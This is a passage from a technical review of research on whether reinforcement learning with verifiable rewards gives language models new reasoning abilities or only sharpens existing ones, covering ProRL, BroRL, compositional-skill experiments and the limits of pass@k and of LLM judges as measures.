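| X xor (Y xor Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The 42 successes in the top two rows involved different variables each time, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised strings. The model also used a shortcut that training had never required, but this shortcut works like the others, by reducing part of the expression to a constant that then drops out. The model never found the shortcut in the bottom row, which depends on a different principle.

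### ProRL and longer training

The experiments described so far used artificial tasks. ProRL is the best-known attempt to get a similar result on a broad range of reasoning tasks. It argues that reinforcement learning needs to run for longer and on more varied problems than in most studies, and that a model trained this way can solve problems that the base model fails to solve even after extensive sampling.

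*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes training of this kind at Nvidia. The team started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The training set held about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in maths, 37,000 in logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming, and 10,000 in instruction following. Training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips.

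The main obstacle to such long training is that the model's output becomes too uniform, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from. A higher sampling temperature only delayed this, so the team also loosened the clipping rule to let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, skipped problems on which every rollout earned the same reward, and kept a small KL penalty.

In a long training run, the KL penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference model, until it outweighs the reward and the updates shrink. To counter this, the team periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and restarted the optimiser, the routine that turns rewards into parameter changes. When they instead extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply.

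In *Scaling Up RL*, average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in maths, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets and got no credit for them. The trained model often made little progress on several harder categories of puzzle. The scores are accuracy averaged over attempts, which could also rise if training only sharpened the model.

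Better evidence for new ability comes from a graph-colouring puzzle, in which the model must colour points so that no two connected points match. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL with its starting model on several sizes of it. On some sizes, ProRL was only more reliable at puzzles the starting model could already solve. With 20 points, the starting model solved none in one or two attempts, while ProRL solved 88% in one and 98% in two. Two attempts are too few to show that the starting model can't solve a puzzle, but Wu and colleagues class this puzzle as one where ProRL expanded what the model could solve. In their overall count, though, such gains were rarer than losses.

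### BroRL and more rollouts per problem

After 3,000 steps, further ProRL training barely improved the model and then made it slightly worse on some tests. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16. The table compares the two approaches. Its last row comes from a longer run that Nvidia reported in *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*.

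| Training after step 3,000 | Rollouts generated | Hours | Maths | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 535 steps, 16 rollouts per problem | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 107 steps, 512 rollouts per problem | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 191 steps, 512 rollouts per problem | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
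| 419 steps, 512 rollouts per problem | – | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

The second and third rows have similar numbers of rollouts, so how the team distributed them across problems seems to matter as well as the total.

Liu and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of a single update, in which the model chooses one token and some choices are correct. Raising the probability of the correct choices in the sample and lowering that of the wrong ones always increases the total probability of being correct. But if the sampled rewards are positive on balance, the update also tends to lower the probability of every choice outside the sample, including correct ones. With more rollouts, the sample is less likely to miss a correct choice. An option with a probability of 1% is missing from about 85% of samples of 16, but from only 0.6% of samples of 512. In the team's simulations,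 no correct choice lost probability when the samples were very large.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration, not from a fundamental limit of reinforcement learning. The gains support this only modestly. With equal compute, the advantage over continued ProRL was statistically significant but small, at 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 test results, and on some benchmarks neither method made steady progress. These comparisons also measure accuracy on a single attempt, so they show that the model could still improve, but not that it gained coverage. The researchers tried no values between 16 and 512, so it is unclear where the benefit begins.

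### Whether a new combination is a new ability

A defender of the sharpening view can answer that these models only combined skills they already had, which is different from inventing a way to reason. Llama already knew the string functions, the small transformer knew the rewriting rules, and Qwen3-4B knew how to remove a gate. The cleanest results also come from artificial tasks or small models, and in studies such as *OMEGA* (2025) and *Select and Improve* (2026), models trained on single skills did not learn to combine them.

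Yuan and colleagues accept that their model recombined what it knew, and they define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. They draw on the psychologist John Anderson's 1982 account of how people acquire cognitive skills, in which learners join simpler skills together and practise the result until it becomes a skill of its own. Abdulsalam and colleagues make a similar comparison with mathematics, where a long derivation becomes a lemma that later proofs can use in one line. If recombination disqualified an ability from being new, most mathematical discoveries would not count as new either.

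The two sides can describe the same change differently. Suppose a solution needs six steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. The model then produces a complete solution once in a million attempts on average, and 1,024 attempts would find one about 0.1% of the time. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.8, the model produces a complete solution in about 26% of attempts. Training has only sharpened the individual steps, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of its reach, which counts as a new ability by the practical standard both sides use.

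The macros go a little further than this example, because each macro is a single step that never appeared in the pretraining text. However, the results on logic circuits suggest that such learning has limits. The model applied a shortcut to another case with the same structure but failed completely on one that needed a different idea. Recombination can therefore produce something that is new in practice but still close to what training rewarded.

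The worry about artificial tasks is harder to answer. Yuan and colleagues chose them because nobody can list the component skills that a model brings to an ordinary maths problem, but they acknowledge that real reasoning is less tidy and leave that test to future work. The results with Qwen3-4B only partly address the concern about tiny models, since its circuits were artificial too. ProRL covers ordinary maths and programming, where researchers can't trace which parts of a solution the base model already had.

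Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested how the formation of new procedures depends on what the model learned in pretraining. They varied how often contractions appeared in the pretraining text and how often one contraction followed another. Reinforcement learning never reliably produced macros when contractions were rare, but it produced more of them, and sooner, when contractions were frequent and came in sequences. In a control run that kept the overall share of contractions the same but broke up the sequences, the model formed few macros even though it had seen the individual rules just as often.

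## The view that the outcome depends on what the base model can already do

Much of the evidence for sharpening comes from benchmarks that base models can largely solve, while the clearest evidence for new procedures comes from tasks that the models could hardly solve at all. A third view holds that this difference explains the disagreement. On this view, the same reinforcement learning can amplify existing solutions, build new ones, or achieve nothing, depending on what the base model can already do.

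### Two measurements to take before training

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring two properties of a model on a given task before reinforcement learning begins. Full-solution support is the extent to which complete correct solutions appear within the number of attempts that is practical during training. Qu estimates it with pass@k at the largest practical k and checks a sample of the correct traces for lucky guesses. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model carries out each component skill when the prompt names the operation and supplies the correct intermediate result. It equals the success rate on the weakest component, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution fail.

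| Complete solutions appear | Component skills work | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Yes | Amplification: large gains at small k, little change at large k |
| Rarely | Yes | Composition, if some attempts earn a reward: gains at both small and large k |
| Rarely | No | Little, until other training supplies the missing skills |

If a model often solves the task but fails tests of the task's components, Qu suspects that the measurement is misleading. The model may be using a different method from the one the tests assume, or recalling a memorised answer.

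Support matters because training can only reinforce what turns up in the rollouts. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, express this as a formula for how much more common a useful step is among rewarded attempts than among all attempts:

increase in share = p × (1 − p) × d / r

Here p is the share of all attempts that contain the step, d is the difference in success rate between attempts with and without it, and r is the overall success rate. Suppose 10% of attempts contain the step, and half of these succeed, compared with 10% of the others. The overall success rate is then 14%, and about 36% of the rewarded attempts contain the step. If p is zero, the increase is also zero, however useful the step would have been.

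### Knowing the parts is not enough

Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. Rotation moves the first digit to the end, and increment adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Rotating 48213 gives 82134, and incrementing that gives 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and an attempt earned a reward only if every intermediate string was correct.

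Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters received different supervised training and then the same 150 updates of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of 150 new problems that each model solved within 64 attempts, before and after GRPO. The post-GRPO figures are averages over three runs.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
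| Rotation, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 combined examples | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, then 100 combined examples | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| Both, then 300 combined examples | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

The models that had learned both operations separately performed each one almost perfectly, yet before GRPO they solved none of the combined problems. Errors in single steps can't explain this, because a model that got each step right 99% of the time and always continued to the next would solve a four-step problem 96% of the time. These models did not chain the operations at all, perhaps because their supervised training had taught them to stop after one, a concern that also applies to the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. GRPO then made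 no difference for two of the three models.

Gemma was the exception. Qu later found in the training logs that, before GRPO, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of them only once, that is one success in about 21,000 attempts. This seems to have been enough for learning to start, and after training the model solved half of the new problems within 64 attempts and 47.6% on the first attempt. The explanation is plausible, but Qu found it only after seeing the result, and the earlier measurement on the test problems had shown no support.

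Primitive coverage was a worse predictor. The three models trained on rotation and then on 300 combined examples still failed almost every test of increment on its own, so primitive coverage would have predicted little improvement, but all three improved. They had learned to use increment inside longer problems, which the separate test did not detect. Qu accepts that coverage has not yet been shown to predict anything beyond what support predicts.

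Component skills do seem to make complete solutions easier to reach. With a hundred combined examples, every model that could perform both operations had some successes to build on, while the models that could perform only rotation had none.

### Practice at combining

*Select and Improve* reports a similar dependence on prior training in finite-field arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 to 10 and sums wrap around, so that 8 + 5 = 2. The problems used arbitrary symbols instead of numbers so that the model couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic. A 1.5-billion-parameter model first learned from worked solutions to one-part problems. In one version of the experiment, it also learned from worked solutions to two-part problems, where the answer to the first part is used in the second.

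GRPO then trained both versions on problems with three to five parts, using eight rollouts per problem. The version that had seen two-part examples improved substantially. The other did not improve, although it had the skills for the separate parts. The paper notes that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions after supervised training on single ones.

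Another experiment in the same paper varied the methods that the model had seen. A forward solution applies the operations in the order given, which suits problems that ask for a result. A backward solution starts from the result and undoes the operations, which suits problems that ask for an unknown starting value. A model taught only the forward method scored 57.0% on harder problems before GRPO and 58.3% after. A model taught both methods started lower, at 47.0%, because it chose between them at random, but it reached 95.7% after GRPO taught it which method suited which kind of problem. It then used fewer methods on any one kind of problem, but still used both across the different kinds.

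Kong and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on problems that nested three functions, drawn from 24 of the string functions devised by Yuan and colleagues. Starting from this model, they ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or three nested functions, then tested the results on unfamiliar problems that nested four. Accuracy was 4.8% before reinforcement learning. Training on single functions raised it by 10.0 points, and training on nested functions raised it by 37.8 points. When the researchers removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning problems and put them back only as single-function exercises, the model still did poorly on deeper problems that used them. Putting them back inside nested problems recovered much of the lost accuracy.

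All these models had been through a supervised stage that may have shaped their behaviour. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* avoids this problem because its main experiments apply GRPO directly to released instruction-following models. The tasks involve operations on data structures, such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Training on sequences of operations also improved performance on single operations, but training on single operations did little for sequences. The gap was widest on a task where separate branches of a calculation must later merge. Every model was nearly perfect at the single steps of this task, but the accuracy of models trained only on single steps fell to almost zero on the whole task as it grew larger.

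### A result that seems to point the other way

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that training on separate skills prepared a model better than training on the combined task. They invented biographies, taught some of the facts to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and supplied others in the prompt. A combined question needs both kinds of fact. For example, one question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model must remember the rest.

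Supervised training on combined questions gave 90% accuracy when the chain of relations was familiar, but only 18% when it included a relation that no training question had used. Supervised training on remembered facts and supplied facts separately gave 35% and 24%, respectively. After reinforcement learning on combined questions, the separately trained model had a larger lead on unfamiliar relations, averaging 48.8% over three runs, against 31.5% for the model first trained on combined questions.

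After training on separate skills, the model with reinforcement learning had a higher pass@k score than the one without it through 512 attempts, whereas after training on combined questions, the two models' curves met by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new skills when the component skills are in place and otherwise only amplifies existing ones.

Their own figures are a reason for some caution about both halves of this conclusion. A model that answers 24% to 35% of combined questions before reinforcement learning can already sometimes combine the two skills. When they repeated the experiment with a Llama model, starting with combined questions did not prevent large gains. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 51% to 84% on familiar chains, and from 41% to 72% on new chains of familiar relations. The gain was small, as expected, only on questions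 with unfamiliar relations, where accuracy rose from 10% to 17%.

### Can these results be reconciled?

The four studies differ in what they call a component skill, in what the model had practised, and in how much exploration they allowed.

| Study | Task | Supervised training | Exploration in reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu | Chains of 2–4 digit operations | Single operations, with or without combined examples | 150 updates | Gains only where some complete solutions had appeared |
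| *Select and Improve* | Arithmetic with 3–5 linked parts | Single problems, with or without two-part examples | 8 rollouts per problem, 500–1,000 steps | Gains only after two-part examples |
| Kong and colleagues | Four nested string functions | Three nested functions | 300 steps | +37.8 points from nested practice, +10.0 from single functions |
| Cheng and colleagues | Questions joining remembered and supplied facts | Each kind of fact separately, or joined questions | 12,800 questions in the main comparisons | Curves stay apart after separate training, meet after joined training |

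Most of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the word "atomic". In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, questions that used only remembered facts already required chaining two to five of them, as did questions that used only facts supplied in the prompt. Their model had therefore practised chaining and lacked only practice in switching between memory and the prompt. This makes it more like the model in *Select and Improve* that had seen two-part problems than like Qu's models, which had learned single operations.

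Overlap between the supervised and reinforcement learning training sets may explain the poor results after training on combined questions. Kong and colleagues varied how many combinations the two sets shared. The model generalised best when they shared none, and worst when supervised training had already covered everything in the reinforcement learning set. Cheng and colleagues drew both sets from the same pool of combined questions, so the model may have had little new to learn from reinforcement learning. Nobody has tested this explanation on their task.

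The results of *Select and Improve* and Yuan and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Before practising on pairs of functions, Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5% of three-function problems. At that rate, eight attempts include at least one success about a third of the time, which gives GRPO something to reinforce. The finite-field model in *Select and Improve* may have had far fewer successes, or none. It was also much smaller, and its problems required it to pass results between different kinds of calculation. *Select and Improve* does not separate these possible explanations.

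One result from Cheng and colleagues doesn't fit an account based on support alone. They fine-tuned two further models on a tenth and a fifth of the combined questions, which gave them about the same accuracy as the model trained on separate skills. The same reinforcement learning then nearly doubled the accuracy of the model trained on separate skills but barely improved the other two. This is better evidence than Qu's experiment that component skills matter, though the overlap problem may affect it too. Models with equal average accuracy can also differ in how their successes are distributed, since one may succeed occasionally on most questions while another always solves a few and never solves the rest.

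### What this view predicts that the others do not

If the conditional view is right, the pass@k curves of the base and trained models should meet on problems that the base model already solves sometimes, and stay apart on problems that it almost never solves but whose steps it can carry out, even within one benchmark. Yue et al. and Yuan et al. could then both be right about their own tests.

On this view, a small amount of supervised training should also be able to make a model start learning from reinforcement learning. One model's pass@64 rose from zero to 55% after training on 300 combined examples followed by GRPO, which the sharpening view gives little reason to expect. Two of Qu's three models failed to learn without any combined examples, which counts against a simple version of the opposing view, that mastery of the parts is enough.

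More exploration should help most when the model succeeds rarely but not never. If it succeeds once in 21,000 attempts, one pass through 2,000 problems with eight rollouts each would have only about an even chance of producing a success. With 512 rollouts each, the same pass would produce about 48. Neither number of rollouts helps if the model never samples a complete solution.

Evidence from ordinary reasoning tasks is thinner. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining. This raised both accuracy and success at large k, whereas supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mainly sharpened the output. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) joined existing maths problems so that the answer to one becomes a quantity in the next. During ordinary training of a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of problems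 solved in every rollout had climbed to about 75%, and the model learned nothing more from them. Training on joined problems instead raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 23.3% to 30.5%, and gradually lengthening the chains during training raised it to 37.9%.

Their largest model, with 30 billion parameters, gained 21 points, but its comparison run scored lower than that of a model half its size, so part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline. All these scores are for single attempts, so they show that training on joined problems is useful, but not that it extends coverage.

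Researchers can also fit the conditional view to any result after the fact, by attributing failures to missing support and successes to support that nobody had noticed. Qu therefore asks researchers to classify each model and task before training, but offers no principled way to set the thresholds. Ordinary maths problems can also be broken into steps in several ways, so a model may fail the test for one set of steps while using another.

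The view also does not explain why models can no longer solve some problems after training. Qu's scheme predicts little change in coverage at large k when the base model can already produce complete solutions, but Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues often found that coverage fell. None of Qu's models lost coverage, so the experiment cannot show when such losses occur.

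## What success in many attempts does and does not show

In these studies, lost coverage means a fall in pass@k at large k, and most of the evidence for the sharpening view is of the same kind. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported the pattern in 2024. Its meaning depends on whether one success in hundreds of attempts is a sign of ability. Critics doubt that it is, because a model can reach a right answer by luck, the choice of k is arbitrary, and ordinary training may lower pass@256 even while the model learns something new.

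### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An AIME answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Language models don't guess this blindly, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, which inflates their scores when they get many attempts.

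One of their examples concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model assumed without justification that the rhombus was a square, then gave one point the wrong coordinates, and arrived at 480, the correct answer. A correct calculation for a square gives 960, so the two mistakes happened to cancel. On a problem about a tetrahedron, the model put several wrong numbers into a formula, wrote that it had calculated the result when it had not, and still gave the right answer.

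Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning trace are correct. The calculation is otherwise the same as for pass@k. Suppose 8 of 1,024 attempts reach the correct answer, but only one of those 8 has a correct trace. Pass@128 is then about 0.66, and CoT-Pass@128 is 0.125.

There were too many traces for people to read, so Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. They prompted it to go through each solution step by step, list any missing steps and any errors in calculation, logic or concepts, and finish with a yes or no. The judge assessed every trace three times, and they drew separate curves for traces with at least one yes, at least two, and all three.

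They applied the measure to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a base model and its trained version, which Yue and colleagues had also compared. The base model again caught up with the trained model and overtook it when only the answers counted. But the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024 when the traces also had to be sound. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which was held after the base model's training data cutoff, so the model can't have memorised its solutions.

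The result did not hold on every test. On MATH-500 and on AMC23, a set of easier competition problems, the base model could find sound solutions with enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement, perhaps because its training problems all had whole-number answers, while many Minerva problems are physics questions with other kinds of answers. In the final version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. In maths, RLVR gave that model no clear advantage at large k, even when only answers reached by sound reasoning counted.

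The final version also covers programming, where guessing is hardly possible. Two models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their shared starting model on most or all of the LiveCodeBench versions used to compare them. One model's lead at large k came entirely from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other programming models. Lucky guesses can't explain that disagreement, so the training recipe probably matters.

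### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

RLVR can improve reasoning traces even though it never rewards sound reasoning directly. Wen and colleagues explain this by assuming that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts are sound, that sound attempts succeed 90% of the time, and that unsound ones succeed 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.26, and the average GRPO advantage is +1.46 for sound attempts and −0.36 for unsound ones. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average.

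However, an attempt with unsound reasoning gets the full reward if its answer is correct. When the team repeated the DAPO training, they looked at the training questions that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, the judge still found errors in the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers to a typical one of these questions. GRPO can't remove these errors, because a question provides no training signal once every rollout is correct.

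### How far to trust the judge

Yue and colleagues checked traces by hand and found at least one sound solution for most of the problems that a model rarely solved. In their AIME sample, discarding the unsound and doubtful cases would lower each model's total by two problems, so the comparison between models would not change. But they had first excluded problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which are probably the easiest to guess.

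An automatic judge can check every problem, but it becomes more likely to accept a faulty trace as the number of attempts, k, grows. Suppose that a base model reaches the right answer 50 times by faulty reasoning and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of faulty traces. The chance that it accepts at least one of the 50 is 92%, and the problem then counts as solved. Requiring the judge to accept the same trace three times would reduce this chance to 0.6% if the three verdicts were independent. They probably aren't, since a judge that misses an error once may well miss it again.

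Mistaken acceptances of this kind would mostly help the model that guesses more, so they can't easily explain the trained model's lead. Mistaken rejections are a bigger worry. The prompt treats a missing step as an error, so the judge might reject brief but valid solutions, and base models may write more of them. Wen and colleagues manually checked problems where a model had a few right answers but no accepted trace, and agreed with the judge about the critical errors it had found.

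Most of their published examples are base-model traces that the judge rejected, which give less assurance about the traces it accepted from the trained model. They acknowledge that training may have taught the model to write traces in which this particular judge finds no error, and describe their reliance on a language-model judge as a key limitation.

In another experiment, which did not depend on the judge, the team collected traces from successive stages of the DAPO training and fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on them. Copies trained on later traces were more accurate on both AIME tests, and a copy trained on the final model's traces nearly matched that model. This held even for traces that the judge had rejected. Later traces were evidently more useful for training, though the judge's verdict reflected only part of what made them useful. Sharpening could produce the same result,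 because traces that show the most reliable method would also raise single-attempt accuracy.

### Why k needs a budget

A program that typed random tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would eventually solve any problem, but it would need about 10^1035 attempts on average to produce a particular 200-token solution. With unlimited attempts, every model's pass@k reaches 100%, so the score no longer distinguishes between models. A score at large k is therefore informative only if someone could make that many attempts and would have a reason to.

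Yue and colleagues make the same point about random sampling. They reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, well within practical resources. This rules out random typing as an explanation, but it doesn't settle how many attempts should be allowed. A programmer with a good set of tests can use one success in 1,024 attempts, while a person with no way to check answers would struggle to pick it out from the 1,023 failures. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness.

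The crossing point also depends on how many steps each problem takes. Suppose a base model gets a calculation right 40% of the time and its trained version gets it right 99.9% of the time. The base model needs 14 attempts to match what the trained model does in one. If each problem instead requires ten such calculations to be right, the trained model still succeeds 99% of the time, but the base model succeeds about once in 9,500 attempts and needs around 44,000 to match it. Base models that overtake trained models after a few hundred attempts on short benchmark problems may therefore not do so on long tasks made of similar steps.

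Varied attempts also help more when k is large. Suppose a base model spreads its attempts over many approaches, while a trained version nearly always uses the most reliable one. If a problem needs an unusual approach, the trained model may fail a thousand times in much the same way, while the base model eventually finds the solution. On another problem, the trained model may use its preferred approach to finish a long argument that the base model would never complete. If the test contains more problems of the first kind, the base model will have the higher pass@1,024 even though training has added ability. Detecting such gains requires checking which problems each model solves.

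### Overtraining

Chen and colleagues, in their study of diversity collapse, argue that standard RLVR works against pass@256 whether or not the model gains ability. They attribute this to overtraining, which means continuing to update on a problem that can no longer add to that score. In their main experiments, they trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, with eight rollouts per problem.

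If one rollout in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8. The chance that 256 attempts would all fail is (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the problem's pass@256 is effectively 1. Further updates can make the model more reliable on the problem, but they can't raise its pass@256. They can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. During the run, the share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went to problems the model already solved nearly every time.

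Between the fifth pass and the last, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but results on other problems improved little. Accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off at about 72%. On Minerva and OlympiadBench, average pass@1 hardly changed, while pass@256 fell by 4.6 points.

The arithmetic is not conclusive, partly because one success in eight can be a fluke. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% will occasionally produce a correct rollout, even though its pass@256 is only 23%. More seriously, the calculation concerns the training problem itself, while the tests measure coverage on other problems. Practice on a solved problem can improve performance on others. For example, the model that Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of string functions also improved on deeper combinations. Experiments are needed to determine whether such updates expand coverage.

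### Problems that entered and left coverage

Chen and colleagues tracked which of 976 test problems a model could solve at least once in 256 attempts as training progressed. The base model solved 711 and failed on 265. After two passes of training, the model could solve 70 of those 265. By the end, it could solve only 38 of them, and it could no longer solve 152 of the original 711.

Some problems enter or leave coverage by chance. If training had changed nothing, a lone success would be equally likely to fall in the 256 attempts before training or the 256 after. Five successes would all fall after training only about 3% of the time. The table shows how many changes remain when more successes are required, counting those after training for problems that entered coverage and those before training for problems that left.

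| Successes in 256 attempts | Entered coverage, of 265 | Left coverage, of 711 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why losses outnumber gains by four to one. The gains are less certain, because 21 of the 38 newly solved problems were solved only once, and among 265 problems, a few could reach five successes by chance.

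Chen and colleagues point out that 68 of the unsolved problems entered coverage at two or more consecutive checkpoints, which a single lucky attempt can't explain. But a low, unchanged success rate could explain it. If a model solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts, there is a 46% chance that all 256 of the base model's attempts will fail, and a 54% chance that each later evaluation will include at least one success.

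### Training only on unsolved problems

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by restricting each run to problems with the same number of correct rollouts out of eight (zero, one, four or eight). They report that the run on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both of the harder benchmarks they plotted. Runs on problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower pass@256, and the drop tended to be larger when more rollouts were correct.

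This supports their account, but having no correct rollouts is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Eight rollouts on a problem with a pass@256 of 99% will all fail about 87% of the time. The runs also differed in their updates. GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout is wrong, so the team used a rule that penalises each wrong attempt regardless of the others. The run on unsolved problems therefore only made wrong attempts less likely, while the run on fully solved problems only made correct attempts more likely. Making a model's usual mistakes less likely may widen the range of approaches it tries, which would raise pass@256 without giving it a new skill.

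Their proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives the most weight to problems where a higher success rate would add most to pass@k. If the true success rate p were known, a small increase in it would raise pass@k in proportion to

k × (1 − p)^(k−1)

Since p is unknown, BBG starts by treating all values of p as equally likely, updates this distribution using the eight rollouts, and averages the formula over the updated distribution. With k set to 16, a problem with no correct rollouts has a weight of 6.0. The weight falls to 2.1 with one correct rollout, 0.66 with two and 0.19 with three. BBG leaves problems with four or more out of the update. It also multiplies the reward for correct attempts by 0.3.

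The table compares BBG with training that uses the same reduced reward on all problems. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | All problems, 20 passes | All problems, 5 passes | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
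| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the gain in accuracy without reducing pass@256 on any benchmark. But on three of the four, its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's, and on the fourth, AIME 2025, the ten-point gain is three problems out of 30. These results are better evidence that RLVR can avoid losing coverage than that it adds much. Simply stopping after five passes also prevented much of the loss on OlympiadBench and about half of it on Minerva. All the figures come from single runs with one model and one training set. Chen and colleagues expect overtraining to be only one of several causes of diversity collapse.

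### What follows when the curves cross

After the curves cross, the base model has reached the right answer to more of the test problems than the model trained with reinforcement learning, at a particular temperature and number of attempts. On programming tasks with thorough tests, this is good evidence that the base model can solve more of those problems in that many attempts. On competitions with short numerical answers, the same conclusion also requires checking the reasoning traces, and the AIME results suggest that this can reverse the ranking of the two models.

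A crossing can also be evidence that training made some solutions rarer. The best evidence for this is problems that the base model solved several times and the trained model never solved, such as the 32 in the table of gains and losses. A crossing doesn't show that training taught the model nothing, because pass@k measures only the balance of gains and losses. It also doesn't establish a limit on RLVR in general, because the size of the loss depended on how long training lasted and which problems it used.

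If a trained model stays ahead of its base model, the lead may reflect new procedures, or solutions that the base model would have found with a larger budget. At small k, part of the lead may be unrelated to reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that the base model's scores rose when they accepted a correct answer in any marked box in its output, and they attribute some of the early gains from RLVR to better presentation of answers.

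Researchers could easily remove some of this uncertainty by fixing the number of attempts in advance, publishing the results for each problem, and evaluating the base model twice. The second evaluation would show how many problems enter and leave coverage even when the model has not changed.

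## How to measure the variety of reasoning

Pass@k doesn't show whether a model has lost some of its methods for a problem. Measuring that loss requires a rule for deciding when two solutions differ. The simplest rules compare probabilities or words and work on any text. Comparing methods requires either a second model to judge them or a task designed so that a program can tell them apart.

### Token entropy

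Researchers commonly monitor token entropy during training. It measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

entropy = −(sum over all tokens of p × log p)

Here p is the probability of each possible token. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split gives 0.47 bits, and certainty gives 0. Averaging the entropy over all positions in the traces gives a single figure for the model.

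Entropy does not distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about method. A model that is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore" has the same entropy at that point as one equally likely to begin an algebraic or a geometric solution. A long trace contains far more choices of wording than of method, so wording can dominate the average.

In *Rebellious Student*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with and without an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for staying uncertain about its next token. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and gave it up to 256 attempts per problem on two AIME competitions. The two pass@k curves were nearly identical, though the version with the bonus did slightly worse at small k. Encouraging randomness at single tokens did not widen the range of problems this model could solve.

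### Varied text that no longer depends on the problem

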